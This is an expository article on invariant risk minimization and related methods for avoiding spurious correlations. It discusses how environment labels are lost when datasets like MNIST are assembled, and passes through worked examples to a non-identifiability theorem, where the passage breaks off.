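# Whether nature provides multiple environments: learning invariant relations from single datasets

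## Spurious correlations, environments and the idea of invariance

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods that aim to produce models that keep working when conditions change. Ordinary training lets a model use any regularity that helps it predict, including regularities that hold only at the places and times the training data came from. Invariant methods compare data from several such conditions and try to keep only the relations that hold in all of them. This comparison requires data separated by condition, but most benchmark datasets are a single shuffled pool. Researchers have done much work on whether they can recover the original divisions from the pool or make a usable substitute for them.

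Spurious correlations are usually illustrated with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so an image classifier can do very well in training by separating green pictures from beige ones. It will then fail on a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment, but the example originates in a real test. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in a pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels were words like "water", "beach" and "seashore", and did not include "cow". The paper then measured the problem using camera traps, automatic cameras that biologists fix in one spot, so that all the animals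 a camera photographs appear against the same background. The classifier mislabelled 19% of the animal images from locations it had seen in training and 41% of those from new locations in the same region, although the overall mix of species was similar.

Arjovsky and colleagues extend the cow example in a way that suggests a remedy. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from the first and 90% of those from the second. Grass goes with cows in both countries, but the strength of the association differs, which hints that grass has little to do with what makes an animal a cow. One hopes that the animal's shape is associated with the label equally strongly in both.

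Each country in this story is an environment, meaning a condition under which people collect data, such as a place, time, instrument or source. Each environment has its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. The green background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but its relation to the label changes between environments. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same in every environment under consideration. A feature may be invariant across two countries but not in a third. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) adopts the philosopher James Woodward's point that calling a relation invariant is incomplete without specifying the changes under which it is invariant.

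### Average error and worst-case error

Ordinary training ignores the difference between the countries. It merges all the examples into one pool, without environment labels (the record of which environment each example came from), and looks for the predictor f with the lowest average loss on that pool:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples and ℓ is a loss function, a numerical penalty for a wrong prediction. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), where "risk" means expected loss. ERM is justified by the assumption that future examples will follow the same distribution as the pool. If that assumption holds, there is no reason to stop using grass as a clue.

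For the case where it does not hold, Arjovsky and colleagues set a different target, the out-of-distribution risk:

R_OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f), over all environments e in E_all

Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss of predictor f in environment e, and E_all contains the training environments and every other environment in which the predictor might have to work. This set is very wide and includes hypothetical conditions, such as a world in which the Sun has been switched off. The out-of-distribution risk is the maximum of Rᵉ(f) over E_all. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them can have a low average loss on the pooled data and still have a very high out-of-distribution risk, because its loss is high in an environment where the cows are on beaches.

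We cannot compute this quantity directly because the maximum includes environments that nobody has observed. We need a connection between the few environments in the training data and all the others, and in this literature that connection is usually causal.

### Why direct causes are the usual candidates

A structural equation model is a list of assignments, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose exposure to a virus causes an illness, and the illness causes a fever. If a hospital gives every patient a drug against fever, it replaces the assignment for temperature but not the one for illness, so people still fall ill from exposure at the same rate. Predicting illness from exposure therefore works as well as before, but predictions based on temperature become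 less accurate.

Each environment can be treated as the result of an intervention on one shared model. If no intervention changes how the label is generated from its direct causes, the label's distribution given those causes is the same in every environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove this for linear models. The label's distribution given its effects can change between environments, as the fever example shows. Its distribution given indirect causes can also change, because an intervention can alter a variable between those causes and the label. The same may happen if some direct causes are left out.

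The argument fails if the way labels are assigned changes, for example if annotators in one country count water buffalo as cows and those in another do not. Features other than direct causes can also be invariant. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, classify film plots by genre. They assume that the genre shapes the text rather than the reverse, and argue that a stable relation can still exist provided the class proportions do not shift between environments. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, drop the causal interpretation altogether. In their example, a clinical study across several hospitals, a feature that predicts the treatment outcome in the same way at every site is useful in a new hospital whether or not it is a cause.

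Economists had known since the 1940s that causal relations stay the same under intervention. Peters and colleagues' main contribution was to reverse the argument and use this invariance as a test for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, goes through every subset of the input variables. For each subset, it tests whether a regression of the label on those variables has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in all environments. It then reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the method's assumptions hold, the reported variables are all direct causes with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%. This guarantee makes the method conservative, and Wu and colleagues note that the reported set is often empty. With a single environment it is always empty, because the subset containing no variables passes trivially. The method also needs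 input variables that are individually meaningful, which pixels are not, and the number of subsets doubles with each new variable. These last two limitations were part of the reason Arjovsky and colleagues looked for a version that would work with neural networks.

### A worked example

Their first example is small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a numerical label Y:

- X₁ ← Gaussian noise with variance s
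- Y ← X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance s
- X₂ ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. There are two training environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20. We want to know what weights a least-squares regression assigns to X₁ and X₂ in each.

Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 whatever s is, since Y is X₁ plus independent noise. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives a weight of 2s/(2s + 1), the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂. Regressing Y on both gives X₁ a weight of 1/(s + 1) and X₂ a weight of s/(s + 1).

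| Regression on | Weight | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | on X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | on X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | on X₁ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| X₁ and X₂ | on X₂ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

(Arjovsky and colleagues write σ(e) in these formulas, a symbol that normally stands for a standard deviation. The formulas are right only if it means the variance, and Lopez-Paz, who is one of the four, writes e² in his restatement.)

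Only the first row is constant, and the small differences in the other rows matter more than they appear to. Applying ERM to an equal mix of the two environments gives a weight of about 0.94 to X₂ and 0.06 to X₁, with a mean squared error of 0.94 on the pooled data. Using X₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 15, about sixteen times as large. ERM minimizes only this pooled error, so it relies mostly on the spurious input X₂.

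In a new environment where the noise variance s drops to 0.1, the pooled rule still has an error of 0.88, because its predictions include the noise in X₂, while the error of the X₁ rule falls to 0.1. If an intervention fixes X₂ at a million, the pooled rule is off by more than 900,000 and the X₁ rule is unaffected. Since E_all in this example includes arbitrary interventions on X₁ and X₂, the rule "predict Y to be X₁" is the only linear rule with finite out-of-distribution risk.

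Several existing techniques fail to find the invariant regression on X₁. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimizing the worst error over the training environments, instead of the average, amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the errors, and every such average favours X₂. Selecting features whose own distribution is the same in both environments would discard X₁, the input one wants, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Even invariant causal prediction fails, because it requires the regression errors to be equally spread in both environments, and those of the X₁ regression are more spread out in the second.

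### Invariant risk minimization

What does stay the same in the example is the average value of Y at a given value of X₁. Arjovsky and colleagues make this their criterion. Let Φ be a representation, a function that turns the raw input into features. Φ meets the invariance condition if

E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e′]

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. In words, once the features are known, the expected label no longer depends on the environment. With Φ(X) = X₁ the expected label is h in both environments. With Φ(X) = X₂ it is 0.952h in one and 0.976h in the other, and the condition fails. For a label with only two values the condition is stronger than it looks, because the expected label then fixes the whole distribution of the label.

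For the common loss functions, squared error and cross-entropy, the best possible classifier on top of a representation predicts from exactly these conditional averages. So the condition is equivalent to saying that one and the same classifier w is optimal in every environment. That is the form in which it enters the training objective, invariant risk minimization or IRM:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
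subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The expression w∘Φ means "compute the features, then classify". The first line is the familiar requirement of low error, summed over the training environments. It is needed because invariance alone is easy to achieve. A representation that maps every input to zero satisfies the condition in the example above but predicts nothing. The second line is new and allows only representations for which no other classifier would have lower error in any single environment. Grass fails this test because the best classifier for the country with 90% green pastures would give it more weight than the best classifier for the country with 80%.

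As it stands the problem is very hard to solve, because checking the second line means solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ] over Φ

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier is a single number w, fixed at 1, that multiplies this prediction. The term Rᵉ(Φ) is still the error in environment e. The gradient ∇_w shows how that error would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero, 1 is the best multiplier for that environment. Otherwise, another multiplier would give a lower error, and the squared gradient measures how badly the condition fails. The number λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 gives ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected a more obvious penalty,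 the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, because in their own example it jumps abruptly at the desired solution, which makes it useless for gradient-based training.

The penalty is easy to follow through in the example. For a linear rule aX₁ + bX₂, the gradient in an environment with noise variance s is zero exactly when

s · [(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)] = b²

With one value of s, a whole curve of pairs (a, b) satisfies this equation, including the ERM solution for that environment. For the equation to hold at both s = 10 and s = 20, the bracket and b² must both be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Choosing a = 0 predicts zero for everything and doubles the error, so the first term of the objective rules it out, leaving the rule that uses X₁ alone. Adding the second environment therefore reduces the curve to two points, even though the regression weights in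 the table differ by only a few hundredths.

With neural networks, the objective has many local solutions, and training is not guaranteed to find the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to unseen ones, but their proof covers only linear models and requires the training environments to be numerous and varied enough.

### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

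To try IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task called Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits. Much of the later work on environments reuses this task. The construction has three steps.

1. Each picture gets a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With a probability of 25%, the label flips. The flipped version is the final label that the model has to predict, so even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
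3. Each picture gets a colour that depends on the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, except that in some share of cases the colour is the wrong one. That share is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second, and 90% in the test environment.

Colour is therefore an effect of the label, like X₂ in the worked example, and the digit's shape corresponds to X₁. Colour alone predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments, which is better than shape can achieve. At test, its accuracy is 10%.

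In the 2019 experiments, ERM reached an accuracy of 87.4% in training but only 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained ERM on pictures without colour, and it scored 73.0% at test. IRM came within about six points of that score, although nobody had specified colour as the feature to ignore. ERM's training accuracy on the coloured pictures is slightly above the 85% that colour alone gives on the pooled training data, presumably because the network also memorized some individual pictures.

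A second benchmark, Waterbirds, is closer to the cow example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in the 4,795 training images 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Label and background together define four groups, the smallest of which (waterbirds on land) has 56 training images. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. An ordinary ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and an average accuracy of 97.3%.

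### Where the environments come from

The Colored MNIST result made IRM well known, but it has not generally carried over to practice. Lopez-Paz himself now calls the evidence that IRM improves on ERM limited. The cases where it does improve are more informative. Grunenwald and colleagues planted shortcuts in three collections of text, such as an extra word that usually agrees with the label, and gave the shortcut a different strength in each of two training environments. They then reversed the shortcut in the test data. IRM beat ERM in all nine of their set-ups, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but was 2 to 12 points less accurate on data like the training data. When they removed the difference between the two environments, IRM reduced to ERM. They also review earlier work on language tasks with naturally occurring environments, such as different genres of writing, where IRM showed little or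 no consistent advantage.

The shortcuts in those nine set-ups arose in three different ways, and IRM worked on all of them. Success therefore seems to depend less on the kind of shortcut than on whether the environments expose it, as Grunenwald and colleagues conclude. But the experimenters built those environments themselves, knowing what the shortcut was.

The theory takes the environments for granted in much the same way. Peters and colleagues begin with data from several experimental settings. Wu and colleagues write that the design of the study fixes the environments. Bottou, in *Learning Representations Using Causal Invariance*, an invited talk on the same programme, asks the audience to suppose that several datasets with different biases are available. That assumption is harmless in a clinical trial across five hospitals, where every record is labelled with its hospital, but false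 for a benchmark whose compilers shuffled their sources together. The IRM objective sums over environments, so somebody has to specify which examples belong to which. Otherwise the sum has a single term, and the ordinary ERM solution satisfies the constraint.

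## How environment information is lost when a dataset is assembled

Most benchmark datasets once had the environment information that invariant methods need. Each photograph was taken at a particular place and time, and each sentence was written for a particular website. Bottou's complaint on his slides, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!", is that people drop this information when they turn the raw material into a dataset.

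### The argument against shuffling

Bottou points out that, unless we know a subject well enough to rule out spurious correlations, our only reason not to expect them to hold in future is that they did not always hold in the past. Yet we found them in past data. Both can be true because data come from different times, places and experimental settings, each with its own biases, and a correlation that depends on the setting varies with it. The evidence against a spurious correlation therefore lies in how it changes from one batch of data to the next. Standard practice, however, is to mix the batches at random and treat the examples as independent draws from one distribution.

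In the cow example, if we merge equal numbers of cow pictures from the two countries, the shares with green pasture, 80% and 90%, average out to 85%. If we then split the merged pictures at random into a training set and a test set, each has a share of about 85%. The training set no longer shows the difference between countries that revealed grass to be an unreliable cue. Grass works just as well in the test set, so a model that relies on it gets a good test score, and its developers have no reason to doubt it.

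Arjovsky and colleagues explain that shuffling is so common because it brings the training and test data closer to the single distribution that ordinary training assumes. Bottou adds that in the 1990s engineers curated their training sets to cover all the cases of interest, for example for the cheque-reading machines that AT&T and its partners deployed. By the 2010s datasets had become too big to curate this way, and biases from the collection process entered them unchecked.

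Bottou's example is a system that should detect whether somebody in a picture is making a phone call. In photographs, a person near a phone is usually making a call, so a classifier that looks for a person near a phone is statistically correct but doesn't detect the call itself. Films have the same bias, but they also contain frames from just before and just after the call, which weaken the association. Someone who keeps photographs and film frames separate can see this difference. MIT Technology Review, reporting on Bottou's 2019 keynote about these ideas, contrasted his advice to keep data from different contexts in separate sets with the usual instinct to gather as much varied data as possible into one training set.

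Taken literally, the slogan is wrong about which step loses environment information. Shuffling a table does no harm if a column records the source of each example, because anyone can sort the table by source again. The information is lost when that column is dropped. Both cases occur in the history of the MNIST digits.

### From NIST to MNIST

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten census forms, and it asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for data for comparing such machines. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes the collection. Thousands of the Bureau's field staff across the country filled in a form with 130 digits, 13 of each digit from 0 to 9. So did 500 high school students in Maryland, whom NIST added as a difficult test from a new population. The two groups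 differed in age and occupation, and NIST also used different methods to cut the digits out of each group's forms. In a first evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations, the students' digits were significantly harder to classify.

NIST had in effect released two environments, with digits written by Census staff for training and digits written by students for testing. A classifier trained on the first was therefore tested under conditions absent from its training data. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, who made MNIST, wanted training and test sets with similar distributions. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reprints their procedure. NIST supplied the students' digits in scrambled order but recorded who wrote each one, so LeCun and his colleagues could sort them by writer. They put the first 250 students into a new training set and the other 250 into a new test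 set, then added digits from the Census staff until each set had 60,000 images. They later cut the test set to 10,000. The files they published contain the images and digit labels but don't identify the writer or the group.

The mixing kept each writer in only one of the two sets, so the MNIST test can measure how well a classifier works on new writers, but not on a new kind of writer, which is what NIST had recruited the students to test.

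NIST kept the writer records, and its full collection includes an arrangement by author. *EMNIST* (2017), which extends MNIST to letters, notes that this arrangement offers little benefit for classification because each writer's group contains digits of several classes. But an invariant method needs groups with several classes, because it compares how inputs relate to labels within each group.

Yadav and Bottou tried to trace every MNIST digit back to its writer. The recipe for MNIST was fairly clear about which digits to select but vague about how NIST's black-and-white images of 128 by 128 pixels had become grey ones of 28 by 28. They guessed at the missing steps, with help from an odd resampling routine in some very old code, and compared the results with MNIST down to the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes. At first they found only isolated matches, such as the lightest zero in each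 set. They used each match to correct the procedure, which produced more matches, until an algorithm could pair up the two full training sets. One surplus zero turned out to be a duplicate that the makers of MNIST had removed. In the final version, QMNIST, 59,853 of the 60,000 training images line up directly with their MNIST counterparts, and the other 147 do so after a shift of one pixel. QMNIST restores each image's writer number and the name of its NIST batch.

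Some of the missing information turned out to be in the MNIST files themselves. Every second image among the first 58,100 training images is a student's. The rest are the Census staff's, in NIST's original order, with long runs from a single person. In the test set, the students' 5,001 digits come first, followed by 4,999 digits from only 48 members of staff. Anyone could have separated the two populations by position in the file. The staff's test digits are very clean and add little to the total error, so the quoted MNIST error rate mostly reflects the students' handwriting.

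Yadav and Bottou advise shuffling the training set, since otherwise about half the images in a typical training batch are likely to come from one writer. This advice is consistent with Bottou's slogan that nature does not shuffle data, because QMNIST now stores the writer separately from the order of the images, so shuffling does not lose that information.

Wagstaff has since used the recovered records to assemble postcodes, cheque amounts and times of day, each in one person's handwriting. The last digit of one postcode is ambiguous, but the same writer's 9 in the middle makes it less likely to be a 9, and the label confirms that it is a 5. The most probable reading of a shape can therefore depend on who wrote it. Wagstaff adds that the records could help determine which writers or collection methods produced the harder digits, and that these questions are still open.

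### What can be recovered

MNIST was a lucky case because its sources still existed and one of the two people looking for them had worked with the dataset since 1994. Whether anyone can recover the environments of another dataset depends on how the information was lost.

Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets causes the least serious loss of environment information. If the data still has a source column, sorting by it groups the examples by source again, as it did for the students' digits. If the file order was the only clue, a shuffled copy is useless, but any surviving copy in the original order is enough.

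When compilers merge several sources without recording which examples came from which, recovering that information depends on access to the originals. Someone has to match each example to its source, and every processing step makes the matching harder. For MNIST, the matching required reproducing a rounding rule from the early 1990s.

Sometimes nobody recorded the metadata, meaning facts about an example such as its date or location. The only option is then environment inference, which means estimating a partition of the dataset into environments from the examples themselves. More can be recovered when an institution has the metadata but withholds them for privacy. For example, a hospital might remove dates, names and sites from its scans before releasing them. An invariant method requires only the grouping of scans by site, so researchers could ask for arbitrary codes such as "site A" and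 "site B" instead of the site names. That request can be hard to grant if a site is small, because even a code can then help to identify patients.

If all the data come from one source, there is no environment information to recover, and only new data can add a second condition. But a dataset can have a single source in one respect and many in another. *YFCC100M* (2015) presents about 100 million photographs and videos, all from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Users uploaded them over ten years, and the first release contained only metadata. Researchers could split the collection by year, but every year would reflect the preferences of Flickr's users. According to *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), the collection is heavily skewed towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, probably because that is what people post there.

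### Traces of the source

Environment inference works only if the examples contain some trace of where they came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, looked for such traces with a game they called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve well-known collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. The collections had different aims, and some contained mostly street scenes or single objects, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cut-out cars from five of them. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection favoured side views, and another had many racing cars.

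These differences affect how well a model trained on one collection works on another. A classifier for finding images that contain cars had a mean score of 53.4 (average precision, out of 100) when its training and test images came from the same collection, and 27.5 when they came from different ones. So the cues that go with the label "car" change from source to source, and a merged dataset would hide the change.

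Much larger and more varied collections still carry traces of their source. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the dataset-identification test with modern neural networks and three huge sets of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six collections, accuracy was 69.2%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the original three. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples.

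In a control experiment in the same paper, Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorize which training image belonged to which set, but on new images it scored about 33%, the level of guessing. A random split creates no environments and leaves no trace, since a classifier can recover a division only if the data on either side of it differ.

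Text datasets also carry traces of how they were assembled. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) compared C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, three text collections that derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and were cleaned in similar ways. A small language model still identified the source of a passage with 74.8% accuracy. In a simpler test with only C4 and FineWeb, it reached 87.4%, and 72.4% after Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and other formatting. Two researchers who tried the two-collection test averaged 63%. Because the raw material is largely the same, the differences the model detects must come mostly from how the collections' makers extracted and filtered it.

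All these classifiers learned from examples whose source was known, which a researcher with an unlabelled pool does not have. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) tried to separate images by source without such examples. They took images from YFCC, CC and DataComp, converted them into features with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into three groups. When the groups were matched to the collections in the best possible way, 46.95% of the images were in the right group, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The same procedure scored 81.8% on the object classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, so it can find categories that differ in content. When they trained a simple classifier on the same features with source labels, it reached 66.9%, so the features do contain information about the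 source. But clustering picks out the largest differences between images, and those are presumably differences of subject.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also dispute what the earlier classifiers had detected. The three collections differ in original image size, and shrinking every image to a common size leaves faint marks that depend on its original size. To test whether networks use these marks, the researchers generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Their three networks assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp. When the researchers blurred the marks by shrinking all the real images further and then enlarging them, accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%.

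Liu and He had considered and rejected this kind of explanation. They blurred their images, added noise and reduced the resolution, and accuracy was still 78.4% at 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4% at 32 by 32. They also had a hundred times as many training images per collection as Saleknia and Sabokrou, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare. Resizing marks clearly account for part of the accuracy. It is uncertain how much of the rest comes from content, because Saleknia and Sabokrou concede that their second resizing did not remove the marks completely.

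### Datasets that kept their labels

Some datasets keep a record of the environment each example came from. WILDS, a collection of benchmarks that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, consists of datasets with environment labels, and the labels determine which data are used for testing. One dataset contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. In another, the label is the camera trap that took the picture, so a model has to recognise animals at new locations, as in the experiment by Beery and colleagues. A set of satellite images has labels for year and region, and the test images are from later years than the training images. For a set of product reviews, the label is the reviewer.

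These labels record different kinds of things. A hospital label combines everything that distinguishes one hospital from another, including its patients, staining chemicals and scanners. A camera label corresponds closely to the background. In two WILDS datasets, the label describes the example itself rather than the conditions in which it was collected. For online comments, it records which demographic groups the comment mentions, and for molecules, it is the molecule's structural core. WILDS calls all of these "domains", but somebody could work out the last two from the examples alone.

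Large text collections from the web often keep their sources too. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that web addresses are readily available in many of these collections, because most derive from Common Crawl. Its training method puts the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents FineWeb, a collection that keeps each page's address, its date and the crawl it came from. The sources in such collections are pooled only when developers pass the text to the model without the addresses.

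### Experiments that nature happens to run

Bottou's argument assumes that useful variation existed before shuffling removed it. The economist Trygve Haavelmo gave a reason to doubt this in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He distinguished the experiments we would like to make, which isolate a phenomenon from other influences, from those that nature produces while we observe. Without a designed experiment, an investigator cannot choose what to vary and must rely on the variation that happened to occur.

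The relevant associations may not have varied between the environments where the data were collected. If pasture appears in 85% of the cow pictures from both of two countries, recording the country doesn't help, because cows are equally associated with grass in each. Similarly, photographs from fifty countries might all show people near phones mainly when they are making calls. Bottou's example needed films, which capture different things from photographs.

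The environments may also differ in a variable other than the spurious one. YFCC, CC and DataComp differ in image size, so partitioning by source could expose a classifier that relies on resizing marks but might not expose one that relies on backgrounds. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce their argument with the NIST writers, but the environments of Colored MNIST differ only in the colouring, not in who wrote the digits. If colour had agreed with the label equally often for every writer, the complete NIST records would not have exposed it as spurious.

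"Nature does not shuffle the data" involves three claims that need separate evidence: that conditions vary, that someone recorded the variation, and that the variation is useful. Conditions vary in almost any large dataset, even one that comes entirely from Flickr. NIST recorded the variation, but the MNIST files left it out, and Yadav and Bottou restored it 25 years later. The variation is useful only if the spurious relation changes between environments while the relation we want to keep does not. Camera traps come close to this, because the background changes from camera to camera and the animals look much the same. With most other environment labels, one has to know or guess which correlation is suspect before one can tell whether the variation is useful. The 2019 keynote, as MIT Technology Review reported it, set a similar condition, that somebody must select the separate datasets well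 and from a full range of contexts.

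## Why pooled data cannot show which correlation is invariant

Suppose a dataset came from several environments and its spurious correlations varied between them, but nobody kept the environment labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can identify the stable correlation from the pooled examples in every such dataset. Their argument starts from a counterexample simple enough to check by hand.

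### One pool with two explanations

The counterexample has two input features, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y, all either 0 or 1. Lin and colleagues modelled it on Colored MNIST, so we can read X₁ as the shape of a digit and X₂ as its colour. Half the labels are 0 and half are 1. In the pooled data, the shape matches the label in 75% of examples and the colour matches it in 85%. Two different processes could have produced this pool, each with two environments of equal size.

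In the stable-shape process, X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Y equals X₁ with probability 0.75 in both environments. X₂ equals Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, which averages to 0.85. Shape (X₁) is the invariant feature and colour (X₂) is spurious, as in Colored MNIST.

In the stable-colour process, X₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y equals X₂ with probability 0.85 in both environments. X₁ then equals Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2, which averages to 0.75. Colour is therefore invariant in this process, and shape is spurious.

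To get the pooled distribution, we multiply the probability of each match or mismatch, in the order in which the process generates them:

| Features that match the label | Stable-shape process | Stable-colour process | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
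| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

Calculating each environment separately gives the same answer. Under the stable-shape process, both features match in 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of examples in environment 1 and 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% in environment 2. Under the stable-colour process, the figures are 68% and 59.5%. Both pairs average 63.75%.

Which feature is better to predict from depends on which process is the true one. Suppose that in a new environment the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time, as colour does in the Colored MNIST test. A model that predicts from colour will be right 10% of the time under the stable-shape process and 85% of the time under the stable-colour process. A model that predicts from shape will be right 75% of the time under the stable-shape process and 10% of the time under the stable-colour process. Someone who has only the pooled data has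 no reason to prefer either model except that colour fits those data better, which is true under both processes.

Collecting more pooled data does not help, because the two processes imply the same four shares in the table and a larger sample only estimates those shares more precisely. If each example is equally likely to come from either environment, any pool of a million examples is as probable under one process as under the other. Someone who thought the stable-shape process twice as likely as the other before looking at the data should still think so afterwards.

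### What environment labels add

With environment labels, the question becomes one of counting. We can work out how often each feature matches the label in each environment:

| | Stable shape, environment 1 | Stable shape, environment 2 | Stable colour, environment 1 | Stable colour, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Colour matches the label | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

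With 1,000 examples from each environment, the typical sampling error in the difference between two of these percentages is less than two points, so a gap of ten points is easy to see. Two thousand examples with environment labels are therefore enough to show which correlation is invariant, while a billion without them are not. IRM's constraint makes the same comparison, and Lin and colleagues note that IRM selects the right feature under either process.

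How training uses the data can make the same difference. *Matrix sensing* is the problem of estimating an unknown matrix from linear measurements of it. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (2024) studies a version in which part of the signal is the same in every environment and part varies. Gradient descent adjusts the estimate using one batch of measurements at each step. Under the paper's assumptions, it recovers the invariant part if each batch comes from a single environment. If the batches are random samples from the pool, it converges to a biased estimate, because every step then proceeds as if there were only one environment.

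Splitting the pool in half at random and treating the halves as environments adds no diversity, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, because both halves follow the same distribution. In each half of the example, shape matches the label about 75% of the time and colour about 85%, so both features look invariant, and an invariant method has no basis for discarding either. The halves will differ slightly by chance, typically by about 0.7 percentage points for colour and 0.9 for shape if each has 5,000 examples. A method that treated these differences as real would rate shape as slightly less invariant, but only because percentages nearer to 50% have a larger sampling error.

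Even genuine environment labels may not help if the environments follow the same distribution. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) shows this for a regression model. In some cases, no analysis can identify the invariant variables from homogeneous environments alone, but adding heterogeneous environments makes identification possible.

A split that isn't random can make the parts differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on arbitrary variables may also destroy the invariance one is looking for. In the example, if we split the pool by whether colour matches the label, colour matches 100% of the time in one part and never in the other. Shape matches 75% of the time in both, so shape looks invariant. If we instead split by whether shape matches the label, shape goes from 100% to 0% while colour stays at 85%, so colour looks invariant. We therefore can't choose between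 these splits without first deciding which feature to trust.

### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues go on to prove that the example is not a special case. They acknowledge that the literature has no single definition of an invariant feature, and adopt the causal one, under which the invariant features are the direct causes of the label. They assume that the data in each environment come from a process of this form:

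Y = g(X_v, ε), where the noise ε is independent of X_v

X = q(X_v, X_s)

X_v stands for the invariant features and X_s for the spurious ones. The function q combines them into the input that the model receives, such as an image, and never turns two different pairs of features into the same input. The pool is a weighted mixture of the environments:

P(X, Y) = Σₑ αₑ P(Xᵉ, Yᵉ), with every αₑ > 0 and Σₑ αₑ = 1

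Theorem 1 states that for any such pooled distribution with P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0, there are alternative invariant features X_v′ and spurious features X_s′ for which

- X_v′ ≠ X_v, and X_v′ ∩ X_s ≠ ∅
- X_v′ and X_s′, together with some noise variables, generate the same distribution P(X, Y)

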